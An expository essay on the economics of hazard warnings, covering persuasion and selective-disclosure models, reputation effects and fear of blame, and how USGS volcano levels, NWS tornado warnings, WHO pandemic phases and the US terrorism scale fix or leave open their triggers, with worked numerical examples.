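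Suppose the town's warner can always run one test, and after each test there is an even chance that it can run another. Each test always detects a real hazard. If each also gave a false positive in a third of safe periods, the warner would find at least one positive to publish in half of all safe periods, and the town would ignore it. But if the false positive rate is only 20%, the warner finds one to publish in a third of safe periods. Taken at face value, that positive would put the probability of a hazard at 0.36. The town knows that the warner picks which results to publish, so it lowers this to 0.25, which is still enough for it to act. The warner therefore still gets the town to act in 40% of periods without making any promise, provided its tests are more accurate than they would need to be if it published every result.

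For warners who care only about the audience's action, Arieli and Stewart prove that this works in general if the warner is sure to have at least one test. If the town's warner might have no test, it can't do quite as well as it would with commitment, because without a test it would stay silent before some hazards, which the best rule never does. The loss is small, though. With a 5% chance of having no test, the warner can still sound the alarm in 38% of periods.

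Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are less optimistic. Their sender publicly commits to one test and can then run more in private. They ask whether, after the public result, the sender would gain by running more tests and publishing only the favorable results. The town's warner wouldn't, because after an alarm the town already does everything the warner wants, and after silence the town is certain that there is no danger.

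A warner can be tempted to break its rule if the town has more than one possible response. Suppose, using the numbers from Dai and colleagues' example, that people prepare if the chance of a hazard is at least 1/3 and evacuate if it's at least 2/3, and that the warner values these responses at 2 and 3. With a prior of 0.10, its best rule is to alarm in 30% of periods, which leaves the posterior at 1/3, so the town prepares. The warner is then tempted to run a second, decisive test in secret and publish the result only if it proves that the hazard is coming. A town that suspects this will take an alarm with no second result as a sign that the second test found no hazard. Its estimate of the chance then falls below 1/3, and it doesn't even prepare. Dai and colleagues show that if the audience is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run, the sender can't do as well as it would with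 full commitment.

The problem disappears if the audience knows how many tests the warner can run, because the warner can then use any remaining tests on something meaningless and publish every result to prove that it has hidden nothing.

The two papers differ mainly over how an audience may respond to unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main result lets the audience form any belief, even if the evidence proves that a hazard is coming. When they require the audience to accept proof, their condition for a sender who cares only about the audience's action becomes the same as Dai and colleagues'. Few towns would ignore proof of a flood because it came from an unexpected test, so the pessimistic answer seems the better guide to warnings with several levels of response.

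Disclosure laws aren't enough to hold a warner to its rule. Of 4,209 clinical trials that had to report results to a US government registry in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% did so within the one-year limit, according to a count that Dai and colleagues cite.

### An audience that counts alarms

Audiences can often see how frequently a warner sounds the alarm but not the evidence behind it. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by breaking it while keeping the frequency of each message the same. For example, a university that has announced how many As it will give can't give everyone an A without people noticing, but it could give the As to the wrong students.

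Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for a warner who cares only about whether the town acts. The town expects 400 alarms in every 1,000 periods. A warner limited to 400 gets 400 periods of sheltering wherever it places them, so it has no reason to move them away from the real hazards. It is therefore enough for the warner to promise the number of alarms, which anybody can check, instead of the whole rule.

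The warner has no reason to place its alarms correctly either, and a slight preference could push it one way or the other. Take a contractor who sells shelter supplies before storms and repairs after them. It profits from every storm that catches people unprepared, so it would move its 400 alarms to safe periods and leave the town unwarned for all 100 storms. The number of alarms would be the same, and a town that understood the contractor's business would ignore them. Lin and Liu's example is a used-car dealer who likes selling any car but would rather keep the good ones, and who therefore cannot credibly tell buyers anything. A forecaster who always wants people to shelter, but most of all when a storm is coming, is like the school in their paper, which wants jobs for all its students but prefers to place the able ones. Moving alarms away from real storms would hurt this forecaster, so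 counting its alarms is enough to keep it to its rule.

Most public warners probably resemble the forecaster more than the contractor, so counting their alarms is a promising safeguard. But an audience needs about a hundred periods to tell a warner who alarms 40% of the time from one who alarms 50% of the time, and counting is not practical for a hazard that occurs once in a generation.

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) describes a similar effort by financial regulators. In 2002, a US industry body began requiring brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and stock prices responded more strongly to those that remained. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the industry may account for some of the difference.

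### A public record

Over time, an audience can also check alarms against what happened. Best and Quigley study a sender who makes no promises and faces a new audience in every period that sees a record of earlier messages and outcomes. The sender's only reason to be honest is that later audiences will then believe it.

Their argument implies that, to deter false alarms, the town must ignore the warner after each one for long enough to cancel the warner's gain. A false alarm in a safe period gains the warner one period of sheltering. An honest warner gets sheltering in one period out of ten, so the town has to ignore the warner for about ten periods.

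Suppose the warner tries to follow its favourite rule, with false alarms in a third of safe periods. The town must punish each of these too, because otherwise the warner would sound one in every safe period. While the town is listening, 30% of periods bring a false alarm, and after each one the town ignores the warner for ten periods. The town therefore listens only a quarter of the time and shelters in 40% of that quarter, or 10% of all periods, which is as often as it would if the warner were honest. A complete public record takes away a patient warner's reward for false alarms, though it doesn't force the warner to be honest.

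The record fails to support the favourite rule because the town can't distinguish a false alarm that the rule allowed from one that broke it. Best and Quigley describe a device that solves this. The seller in their example shakes a coin under a cup before learning the quality of the goods, and the customer lifts the cup after the sale. Similarly, the town's warner could roll a die in a sealed box before each reading and sound a false alarm only if the die shows one or two. The town can open the box afterwards and see whether the warner kept to its rule. If the record of hazards is accurate, no punishment is needed and the warner gets its 40%.

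Records are seldom fully accurate. If the record misreports one outcome in ten, an honest warner is sometimes punished for a false alarm it didn't raise, and its share of sheltering falls from 10% to 8.9%. Best and Quigley propose showing the audience less. A rating body keeps the full history but publishes only a "good" or "bad" rating, which it reviews after many periods, on a date the audience doesn't know. Errors average out over that time, so the body rarely punishes a warner that has kept to its rule. Just before a review, the warner can sometimes raise extra false alarms without being punished, but the audience doesn't know when that is. The warner's influence under this scheme comes close to what full commitment would give it. The published version of the paper, *Persuasion for the long run*, extends the result to any communication the sender prefers to a single round of cheap talk.

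Best and Quigley present the rating as an improvement on the full record, and it can be one in trade between a seller and its customers. In the town's case, the warner may get all the benefit. If the warner uses the rating to support its favourite rule, the town loses 10 per period, compared with 2.5 under an honest warner with a complete record.

### Doubts about the warner's information

In all of these models the audience worries about the warner's honesty and takes its competence for granted. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020) reverse these assumptions in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*. In their model, designed with the World Health Organization (WHO) in mind, a public agency warns a stakeholder, such as a member state, about one threat after another. The stakeholder understands the agency's warning policy but is unsure how accurate its information is. The agency's reputation is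 the stakeholder's belief about that accuracy.

The agency starts each period with the reputation it has earned so far. It privately receives early information about a possible disaster and decides whether to warn. The stakeholder weighs the warning by that reputation and decides whether to take precautions. After the disaster happens or doesn't, the stakeholder compares the outcome with the warning and revises the agency's reputation, which carries over to the next threat. The agency therefore has to get the right response today without reducing its chance of getting one later.

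Alizamir and colleagues find that an agency's best warning policy depends on its reputation. When its reputation is low, the agency plays down threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. When its reputation is moderate, it reports everything it knows. When its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates threats, and does so more as its reputation declines.

A much simpler model of the town, with different assumptions and numbers, produces the same pattern and suggests a reason for it. Suppose the warner's instruments are either perfect or worthless, and nobody, including the warner, knows which. Worthless instruments signal danger at random in a tenth of periods. The warner's reputation is the probability the town assigns to the instruments being perfect. Above all, the warner wants the town to shelter whenever the instruments signal danger. Its second aim is for the town to still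 listen in the following period, and it distorts its reports no more than these aims require.

Suppose an honest warner with a reputation of 0.5 sounds the alarm because its instruments signal danger. The town puts the chance of a hazard at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and takes shelter. If the hazard arrives, the warner's reputation rises to 0.91. If it doesn't, the reputation falls to zero and the town ignores every later alarm, because perfect instruments never signal danger falsely.

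Now suppose that the warner's rule, which the town knows, adds a false alarm after 2.4% of safe readings. An alarm that proves false may be one of these, which carry no information about the instruments, so the reputation falls only to 1/6. That is the lowest level at which the town will still act on an honest alarm, since 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.25. This slight exaggeration protects the warner against the effect of a false alarm, but not of a missed hazard.

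| Reputation | Does the town act on an honest alarm? | Warner's best distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | No | Withholds the alarm after 17% of danger signals |
| 0.16 | No | Withholds the alarm after 52% of danger signals |
| 0.25 | Yes | None |
| 0.35 | Yes | False alarms after 5.6% of safe readings |
| 0.5 | Yes | False alarms after 2.4% of safe readings |
| 0.8 | Yes | False alarms after 0.5% of safe readings |

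A warner with a strong reputation needs very few false alarms as insurance, but the number rises as its reputation weakens. Below a reputation of about 0.31, the false alarms needed would make today's alarm too weak to act on, so the warner reports honestly and accepts the risk.

When the warner's reputation is below 1/6, nobody acts on an alarm, so it loses nothing by withholding one. It wants to become believable, and the most likely way is through a quiet period in which nothing happens, which raises its reputation slightly. Withholding some alarms makes such periods more common. It can't withhold too many, because the town learns nothing from the silence of a warner that hardly ever sounds an alarm. But the closer its reputation is to 1/6, the less each quiet period has to raise it, and the more alarms the warner can withhold. At a reputation of 0.16, withholding raises the chance that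 the town will listen next time from 85% to 88%.

Critics have accused WHO of both kinds of distortion. According to *COVID-19* (2020), a question-and-answer article by Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, they said that it exaggerated the relatively mild H1N1 influenza outbreak of 2009 and was too slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The usual explanation is a conflict of interest, involving drug companies in the first case and European mining interests in Guinea in the second. De Véricourt's *Warning against a pandemic* suggests instead that WHO may have misread ambiguous early evidence, or may have been protecting its ability to get a response next time. He doesn't claim to know which is right, and says that only careful statistical work could confirm or refute the model. There have been too few emergencies for that, and an outsider can't tell from one late declaration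 whether the agency was being cautious or serving outside interests.

Other models of reputation point towards restraint. In Smirnov and Starkov's *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (2026), an analyst who knows their own competence chooses when to make a prediction. Any prediction damages the analyst's reputation in the short run, while silence slowly improves it. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich's *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (2025) finds that analysts with high reputations make fewer risky calls and are right more often when they make them. In Alizamir and colleagues' model, by contrast, a highly regarded agency sometimes warns too much. The effect of reputation depends greatly on what the audience is trying to find out, so a warner's concern for its reputation isn't by itself a reason to expect either too many alarms or too few.

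### Fear of looking alarmist

Evidence suggests that people lean towards silence when a danger is large but improbable. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including American and Chinese samples, local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. Participants were reluctant to warn because they expected that, if the danger didn't materialise, others would see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. This reluctance held for natural, technological and financial risks, and was stronger when the person would be the only one warning and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence behind it.

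A small change to the cost-loss rule shows how such fear raises a warner's threshold. Suppose the warner cares about the audience's costs exactly as the audience does, but also suffers blame worth B whenever an alarm proves false. It will then sound the alarm only if the probability of the hazard is at least

(C + B) / (L + B).

In the town's case, where protection costs 25 and the loss is 100, blame worth 25 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40. The distortion is larger for rare catastrophes. If protection costs 25 and the loss is 2,500, people should act at a probability of 0.01, but a warner who fears blame worth 250 will wait until the probability is 0.10, ten times the right threshold. Warnings about such dangers are also the most likely to bring blame, because alarms that an honest warner raises at a probability of 0.01 will be false 99 times in 100.

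Fear of blame counteracts a warner's desire for action, so a moderate amount of it can help the audience. In the forecast example, a warner who wants only action has a cutoff of 0.5, and the audience gains as fear of blame raises that cutoff towards the audience's own threshold of 0.75. Raising it further hurts the audience, and a cutoff of 0.9 leaves it as badly off as one of 0.6. If the warner already shares the audience's interests, any fear of blame makes the audience worse off.

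Caviola and colleagues suggest that experts should be able to warn anonymously. This would remove the fear of blame, but also the individual record that lets an audience tell a careful warner from a careless one. An anonymous panel that published its combined forecasts and their outcomes could avoid some of that loss.

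## Published alert levels at hazard agencies

An audience can interpret an alarm more easily if the warner has put its alarm rule in writing, and many public agencies have published scales of alert levels. To bind an agency in the way the theory requires, a scale must specify in advance which evidence leads to an alarm, and outsiders must be able to tell whether the agency followed it.

A written code can specify a measurement, a trigger and a consequence. The measurement is what the agency observes and on what scale, such as the height of a river at a certain gauge. The trigger is the reading at which the alert level changes. The consequence is what somebody must then do, such as close a road.

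Kamenica and Gentzkow's kind of commitment needs a fixed measurement and a fixed trigger, but not a fixed consequence, because in their model the audience decides whether to act. Fixing the consequence can even remove a safeguard. The town's warner had to stop at 300 false alarms in 1,000 periods because the town would have ignored its alarms if there had been more. A town that had to obey every alarm could not enforce that limit.

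### Volcano alert levels

The US Geological Survey's five volcano observatories have shared one alert scale since 2006. *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) defines its four levels. NORMAL is a volcano's usual background state. ADVISORY means that at least one monitoring reading is outside the usual range. WATCH means either that unrest has grown and an eruption is likely but not certain, or that an eruption is under way but poses little danger to people on the ground. WARNING means that a highly hazardous eruption is imminent, suspected or under way. The observatories don't assign NORMAL to a quiet-looking volcano that has no instruments on the ground, so the lack of an alert there doesn't mean that the volcano is in its background state.

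The USGS volcano alert scale has no numerical thresholds. Natalia Deligne, a geologist at the Hawaiian observatory, explained in *What are Volcano Alert Level and Aviation Color Code* (2022): "We do not have set thresholds: each situation is different." Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, drew on 93 interviews with observatory staff and users of their alerts. They found that the scientist in charge decides when to change the level, usually once the staff agree, and then telephones the main agencies before sending the written notice. USGS does not tie protective actions to the levels. It leaves those decisions to local officials, who also receive a description of the volcano's activity.

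Sulphur dioxide output at Mount Spurr in Alaska rose from under 50 tonnes a day in December 2024 to about 450 in March 2025. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months* (2025) called an eruption "likely, but not certain", which is almost word for word the definition of WATCH. Yet the observatory stayed at ADVISORY and explained that it would go higher only if an eruption looked likely within hours or days, a time limit that the written definition does not contain. The magma stalled, and the observatory's *AVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025) of 20 August returned the volcano to NORMAL.

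Similar restraint turned out differently at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. In October 2022, USGS's *Hawaiian Volcano Observatory Daily Update* (2022) described the volcano as in "heightened unrest", another phrase from the definition of WATCH, but USGS kept it at ADVISORY because there were no signs of an imminent eruption. The volcano erupted late on 27 November, and USGS (2022) moved it straight from ADVISORY to WARNING. The lava stayed in the summit area that night, so skipping WATCH probably did little harm. In both cases the observatory used a higher cutoff for WATCH than a reader of the definitions would expect. People could work this out from the full statements, but not from the level alone.

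Observatories elsewhere specify more in advance. Fearnley and Beaven note that Japan's levels specify the danger area and the extent of evacuation. New Zealand's scientists have developed a 0-to-4 index of unrest based on thresholds for ten kinds of reading. Papale, in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, credits the index with removing much of the vagueness, but points out that its designers did not specify how it relates to the higher alert levels.

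### Tornado warnings

The National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023) is the manual for the agency's local forecast offices. Forecasters should issue a tornado warning when radar indicates an existing or developing tornado, or when they have reliable reports of one. The manual doesn't define which radar readings indicate a tornado. Its threshold for severe thunderstorms is much more exact, at 58 mph winds or hail one inch across, though forecasters still have to estimate both.

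The manual also has criteria for a "tornado emergency", the gravest form of warning. There must be a severe threat to life, catastrophic damage that is imminent or under way, and confirmation by radar or reliable witnesses. Even when these criteria are met, the office may choose not to declare one, and the staff must decide as a team. Every tornado warning includes a request for broadcasters to activate the national Emergency Alert System, but it only advises residents to take cover, and they decide for themselves whether to do so.

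Wording this loose lets forecasters change their cutoff without changing the rule. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, used warnings from 1986 to 2016 to infer what forecasters valued. From 2002 to 2011, forecasters warned of about two-thirds of tornadoes before they touched down. From 2013 to 2016, they warned of only half in advance. The false-alarm ratio also fell, and the average notice for tornadoes warned of in advance dropped from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes afterwards.

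Weaker tornadoes are harder to warn of, but Brooks and Correia calculate that changes in the mix of tornadoes explain less than a tenth of the drop in the hit rate. They attribute the drop to shorter default warnings and an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Whether fewer false alarms justified more missed tornadoes depends partly on how false alarms affect people's response to later warnings. Either way, residents who had learned before 2012 how much risk remained when no warning was issued would have underestimated that risk afterwards.

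### Pandemic phases and health emergencies

The World Health Organization's 2009 influenza guidance came much closer to a binding rule. Phase 5 meant sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant that the same virus was also causing such outbreaks in at least one country in another region. The criteria did not include severity, and the director-general decided which phase to declare.

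H1N1 influenza tested this rule within weeks. WHO reached phase 5 on 29 April 2009. In May, Britain and Japan, where the virus was spreading, were among the countries urging the director-general, Margaret Chan, to consider severity before declaring phase 6. Chan declared it on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported cases. Critics thought the virus had met the written criterion earlier. WHO could wait because it depended on governments to report whether the virus was spreading in their communities, and some of them didn't want the declaration.

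Several governments had signed contracts that committed them to buying vaccine once WHO declared phase 6. This tied an expensive purchase to a trigger based only on geographical spread, and the disease proved mild for most people.

The declaration damaged WHO's credibility. IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reports that critics accused WHO of removing references to severity from its guidelines in April 2009, which WHO denied. In 2011, a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported no evidence of malfeasance, but criticised the lack of a usable measure of severity and a scale with more phases than distinct responses. In 2013, WHO introduced a simpler scale and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments, which separated the alert phase from the response.

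The International Health Regulations govern WHO's emergency declarations. Governments must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The rule for declaring an emergency is much looser than the rule for reporting. The director-general considers an expert committee's advice along with other evidence, but does not have to follow the advice.

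The 2022 mpox outbreak showed how much discretion the WHO director-general has over declaring an emergency. Nine members of the emergency committee opposed a declaration and six supported one, but Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on 23 July. The rules allowed this, though anyone predicting his decision from the committee's majority view would have been wrong.

The 2024 amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025 for most member states, but not for the United States, which rejected them. The amendments add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social and economic disruption, and that needs a stronger international response. This answers the complaint of 2009, since wide spread alone is no longer enough. But each of the first three conditions can be met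 by a high risk of it happening, the amendments attach no probability to "high risk", and the director-general still decides. The recommendations that follow don't bind governments.

### The terrorism colour scale

In a March 2002 directive, President George W. Bush created a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorist attacks, from green (low) to red (severe). Officials had to consider whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific and imminent, and how grave the attack could be. The directive didn't explain how to weigh these factors, and the public couldn't have checked the result because the intelligence was secret. The attorney general chose the colour at first, and later the secretary of homeland security did.

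The measures tied to each colour were the most firmly defined part of the system. Federal agencies had to have protective measures ready for each colour. States, cities and companies could choose their own, but many cities felt obliged to respond. In March 2003, when the level was orange and the Iraq war was starting, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security.

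Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in 2009 that some cabinet colleagues had wanted to raise the alert level just before the 2004 presidential election, after Osama bin Laden released a new video. Ridge opposed the change and wondered whether the motive was security or politics. Others involved denied any political motive. The level didn't change, but if it had, the public would have had no way to tell whether the reason was political.

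The national level never fell below yellow in nine years. An emergency manager told Fearnley and Beaven that people had come to ignore the scale because it stayed at one level for so long.

The Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded levels in April 2011 with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and impending. Each alert describes the threat as far as secrecy allows and expires on a set date unless officials decide to extend it. The department had issued neither kind by December 2015, when it added a milder "bulletin" because the cutoff for alerts had proved so high. Up to the middle of 2025 it had published only bulletins.

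### What each agency fixed

| Scale | Measurement | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US volcano levels | Not fixed | In words | Notices and phone calls only |
| Japanese volcano levels | Not fixed | By area in danger | Fixed, including evacuation |
| US tornado warnings | Radar or reliable reports | In words | Alert request to broadcasters |
| US severe thunderstorm warnings | Wind speed and hail size | Fixed in numbers | Alert request where states require it |
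| WHO influenza phases, 2009 | Community spread, by country | Fixed in numbers | Left open by WHO, fixed in some vaccine contracts |
| WHO emergency declarations | Not fixed | List of factors | Non-binding recommendations |
| US terrorism colours, 2002–2011 | Not fixed | List of factors | Fixed for federal agencies |
| US terrorism alerts since 2011 | Not fixed | In words | Advice, with an end date |

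Only the thunderstorm warnings and the 2009 influenza phases have both a defined measurement and a numerical trigger. The colour-coded terrorism alerts were furthest from what the theory requires, because the government specified what federal agencies had to do but not when they would have to do it.

### Why agencies keep discretion

Agencies have good reasons not to tie alert levels to fixed triggers. The evidence often takes a form that nobody foresaw. A scientist at the Cascades observatory told Fearnley and Beaven that each volcano has its own "personality". Background readings also change. USGS notes that scientists may come to treat an increase in steam or earthquakes as normal if it lasts long enough. A fixed trigger would then keep setting off the alarm at a harmless volcano.

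Liability can also affect how agencies design and use alert levels. An Italian court convicted seven experts in 2012 over the reassurance they gave before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, although appeal judges later cleared six of them. In the United States, people who use volcano alerts told Fearnley and Beaven that observatories hesitate to raise the level until they are more certain, because a change counts as a formal warning under federal disaster law. American law also gives agencies a reason to avoid firm rules. The federal government is generally immune from lawsuits over its employees' discretionary choices, but in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that this immunity doesn't cover a failure to follow a specific mandatory instruction. If the weather manual required forecasters to warn at a given radar reading, every missed reading could bring a lawsuit.

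Alarms are also expensive, even when nobody evacuates. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The potential economic impact of volcano alerts* describes research suggesting that house prices fall when an alert stays above NORMAL for a long time. Papale cites earlier interviews by Fearnley in which observatory staff described weighing social as well as physical risks when they changed a level. In terms of the cost-loss rule, they were estimating q and also partly deciding C and L for the audience.

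This caution may explain some missed warnings. Fearnley and Beaven cite a worldwide count from 1990 to 2013 in which only 30% of the alert levels before larger eruptions accurately reflected the hazard. The researchers who made the count urged observatories to raise levels more freely, but this advice addresses only missed eruptions. An observatory that followed it would miss fewer eruptions but have more episodes like Mount Spurr, with the level at WATCH.

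### The case for and against binding criteria

An audience that doesn't know an agency's cutoff may ignore alarms it would act on if it did. In the forecast example, the audience needs a probability of at least 0.75 before it will act. Suppose the agency is equally likely to be a careful one, which sounds the alarm at forecasts of 0.75 and above, or a jumpy one, which starts at 0.3. The forecasts behind the careful agency's alarms average 0.875. But the jumpy agency would sound the alarm in 70% of periods and the careful one in only 25%, so the average forecast behind an alarm from an unknown agency is just 0.71, and the audience ignores it. If the agency is careful and could prove its cutoff, the audience's average cost would fall from 50 to 46.9.

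Even a well-meaning agency can therefore gain from binding itself to fixed criteria. Such criteria also protect it from pressure, since a secretary of homeland security with a numerical trigger could have cited it in response. And they give each level the same meaning everywhere. Fearnley and Beaven describe an Alaskan pilot who flew to Hawaii while Kīlauea was at orange, the aviation equivalent of WATCH. In Alaska, orange had usually meant that an ash eruption might be coming, so the pilot expected a diversion. Kīlauea was already erupting, but its small plume affected only low-level flights nearby.

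The main argument against binding criteria is that an agency can bind itself only to what it can measure, which may not be what the audience cares about. WHO's 2009 phases had the clearest trigger of the four agencies' main scales, but they caused the most trouble because they measured spread and most people cared about severity. Binding also matters less for an agency that would choose a sensible cutoff anyway, if the audience knows it would.

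Fearnley and Beaven argue against further standardisation because the people who used the alerts valued early, uncertain news over precise wording, and they got that news through phone calls, planning meetings and personal trust. A user from the US Forest Service complained that in 2004, state emergency managers and others sat debating the words of a statement when they should have been calling people. Phone calls also avoid the legal weight of a formal warning. But they reach only people on the call list, so a resident who sees just the published level gets the most cautious version of what the scientists think.

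Papale proposes that scientists stop setting alert levels in most high-risk areas and instead publish the probability of an eruption, with its uncertainty. Elected officials would decide in advance which probabilities trigger which actions, using the cost-loss rule. Fearnley and Beaven reply that nobody can separate the roles so neatly, because scientists have to understand the officials' problems to tell them anything useful.

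They are probably right about how crises work, but this doesn't defeat Papale's proposal. A probability is also a judgement, and a nervous panel could shade it, but it is much easier to check than a word like "heightened". Over many episodes, outsiders can compare the published probabilities with what happened, and in any single episode they can see whether officials acted at the probability they had announced. If scientists can't agree on a probability, an index like New Zealand's is a weaker substitute. It leaves the observatory free to keep the level where it is when the readings rise, but everyone can see the rise and ask why the level hasn't changed.

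## One public warning for people with different action thresholds

Hazard agencies send most alerts to everyone at once, but people have different action thresholds. A hotel that would have to send its guests home may want stronger evidence before evacuating than a family that can drive to relatives. An agency that warns both with one announcement has to decide whose threshold to target.

### Two groups and one alarm

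Suppose a share w of the public, the ready group, acts when the hazard probability reaches 0.2, and the rest, the reluctant group, wait until it reaches 0.5. If the hazard causes each unprotected person a loss of 100, these thresholds imply that protection costs 20 for the ready group and 50 for the reluctant group. The warner has perfect instruments, wants as many people as possible to act, and can only make public announcements. The prior probability of the hazard is 0.10, so nobody acts without a warning.

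A weak alarm, which leaves the posterior at 0.2, can sound in half of all periods (0.10/0.2). Only the ready group obeys it, so on average a share w/2 of the public shelters. A strong alarm, which leaves the posterior at 0.5, can sound in only a fifth of periods (0.10/0.5), but everyone obeys it, so on average a fifth of the public shelters. The weak alarm gets more people to act if w/2 is greater than 0.2, or w is greater than 0.4. This cutoff is the ratio of the two thresholds (0.2/0.5) and is the same for any prior below 0.2.

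The table gives the results when each group is half of the public. Without warnings, each group would lose 10 per period.

| Rule | Ready group acts | Reluctant group acts | Share of public acting, on average | Ready group's cost | Reluctant group's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak public alarm | 50% | 0% | 25% | 10 | 10 |
| Strong public alarm | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 | 10 |
| Separate private alarms | 50% | 20% | 35% | 10 | 10 |
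| The truth | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2 | 5 |

With w at 0.5, this warner chooses the weak alarm. The ready group then gets too many warnings and obeys 400 false alarms in every 1,000 periods. An alarm precedes each of the 100 hazards, but the reluctant group ignores every alarm because so many are false.

If the ready group were less than 40% of the public, the warner would switch to the strong alarm, and the ready group's cost would fall from 10 to 4. People with low thresholds do better as a minority because the warner then needs an alarm strong enough to convince people with higher thresholds.

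### Why an alert might have levels

In a stormier season with a prior of 0.30, the ready group shelters by default, so a silent warner gets half of the public to act. A strong alarm in 60% of periods, with certain safety in the rest, would get everyone to act 60% of the time. The warner can do better with two levels of alert, a lower one that leaves the posterior at 0.2 and an upper one that leaves it at 0.5. If it uses the upper level in a share a of periods, the posteriors average back to the prior when

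0.5a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.30,

so a is 1/3. Everyone acts on the upper level and the ready group also acts on the lower one, so 67% of the public acts on average. For any w between 0.4 and 1, this rule beats both silence and the strong alarm.

Over 900 periods, the upper level would appear 300 times, with 150 hazards, and the lower level 600 times, with 120 hazards. The ready group would shelter in all 900 periods, although 630 of them are safe. The lower level is partly reassuring, but never enough for the ready group to stop sheltering. The reluctant group would be unprotected during the 120 hazards that occur under the lower level. Neither group would be better off than with no warnings.

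If the season changed, the same warner would end up with a three-step scale, alternating between silence and the lower level in quiet months and between the lower and upper levels in stormy months. The stormy-month pattern could look like the US terrorism scale, which never fell below yellow in nine years. But officials who feared blame for a missed attack would also have kept the level up.

A warner who has only a forecast may use silence and both alarm levels in one season. Suppose forecasts are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and half the public has a threshold of 0.6 and half a threshold of 0.8. With a single alarm, the warner can get at most 40% of the public to act on average. With two levels, it can get 45% by staying silent in 40% of periods and using each level in 30%. For example, it can issue the upper level for forecasts from 0.65 to 0.95, and the lower level for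 forecasts from 0.4 to 0.65 and above 0.95. Including the forecasts above 0.95 brings the lower level's average up to 0.6. If higher forecasts always had to get higher levels, adding a second level would not increase the average share of the public that acts.

A warner who only wanted to serve the public would also use two levels here, starting at 0.6 and 0.8, because each group would then act exactly when it would if it could see the forecast. We can therefore infer a warner's motives from where the levels start, but not from the use of a graded scale, such as the US volcano observatories' WATCH and WARNING or Google DeepMind's two-level scheme for dangerous abilities in its AI models.

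### Private warnings and leaks

A warner who could contact each group separately could sound the weak alarm for the ready group and the strong one for the reluctant group. With a prior of 0.10, this would get 35% of the public to act, compared with 25% under the best public rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their method extends easily to this case if people don't care what others do, because the warner can then solve a separate problem for each group. For public messages, the warner first has to add the groups' payoffs into a single graph. In *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021), the sender's loss from having to speak publicly is the sum of the separate concave closures minus the concave closure of the sum, which here is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10.

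With a prior of 0.30, a private warner would tell the ready group nothing at all, since it already shelters in every period.

Private warnings work only if people don't compare them. At a prior of 0.10, the reluctant group hears an alarm before every hazard, so any period in which it hears none is safe. If the ready group learns when the reluctant group has heard no alarm, it will not shelter in 300 of the 500 periods in which it otherwise would have. Only 20% of the public will then act on average, which is worse for the warner than the weak public alarm. It does no harm for the reluctant group to learn of the ready group's alarms if the warner sounds the reluctant group's alarm only when it also sounds the ready group's.

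Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, work through a similar case with a seller and three buyers, who range from easy-going to extremely sceptical. The seller recommends a good product to all three. It nearly always recommends a bad one to the most easy-going buyer alone or to everyone except the sceptic. If the sceptic mentions getting no recommendation, the others know the product is bad, and the seller's expected profit from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002.

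The seller can protect itself by sometimes withholding recommendations for good products too, so that a missing recommendation no longer proves the product is bad. Haghtalab and colleagues give each buyer an even chance of receiving a recommendation when the product is good, and cut the recommendations for bad products to a quarter. The scheme survives any single leak, with a profit of about 0.22 from bad products. Each further leak it must survive halves the guaranteed profit again. In the worst cases, the number of leaks that eliminates the advantage of private messages over public ones grows only logarithmically with the size of the audience. A hazard agency that copied this scheme would have to leave random households without an alarm before real hazards.

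People may also pass warnings on deliberately. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) considers a drug firm that faces believers, who would take its drug anyway, and sceptics. The firm wants only the sceptics to see its trial results, since a bad result would put the believers off. It sends the results to a few people, and anyone who is persuaded passes them on. If sceptics and believers are equally well connected, the results reach both equally often, and the firm does no better on average than with a public announcement. Using the network can help if the sceptics are much better connected, or if the firm dislikes risk. Its sales vary less because some people never hear anything, which makes hearing nothing weaker evidence of a bad result.

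### When the warner doesn't know people's thresholds

Letting people choose which alarm to receive would not help a warner who can't tell the two groups apart, because everyone in the ready group would sign up for the strong alarm, which cuts their loss from 10 to 4. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that no such menu can do better than a single public rule if people choose between two actions and their thresholds are unrelated to the hazard. A menu can do better when there are more than two actions, such as staying, preparing and evacuating.

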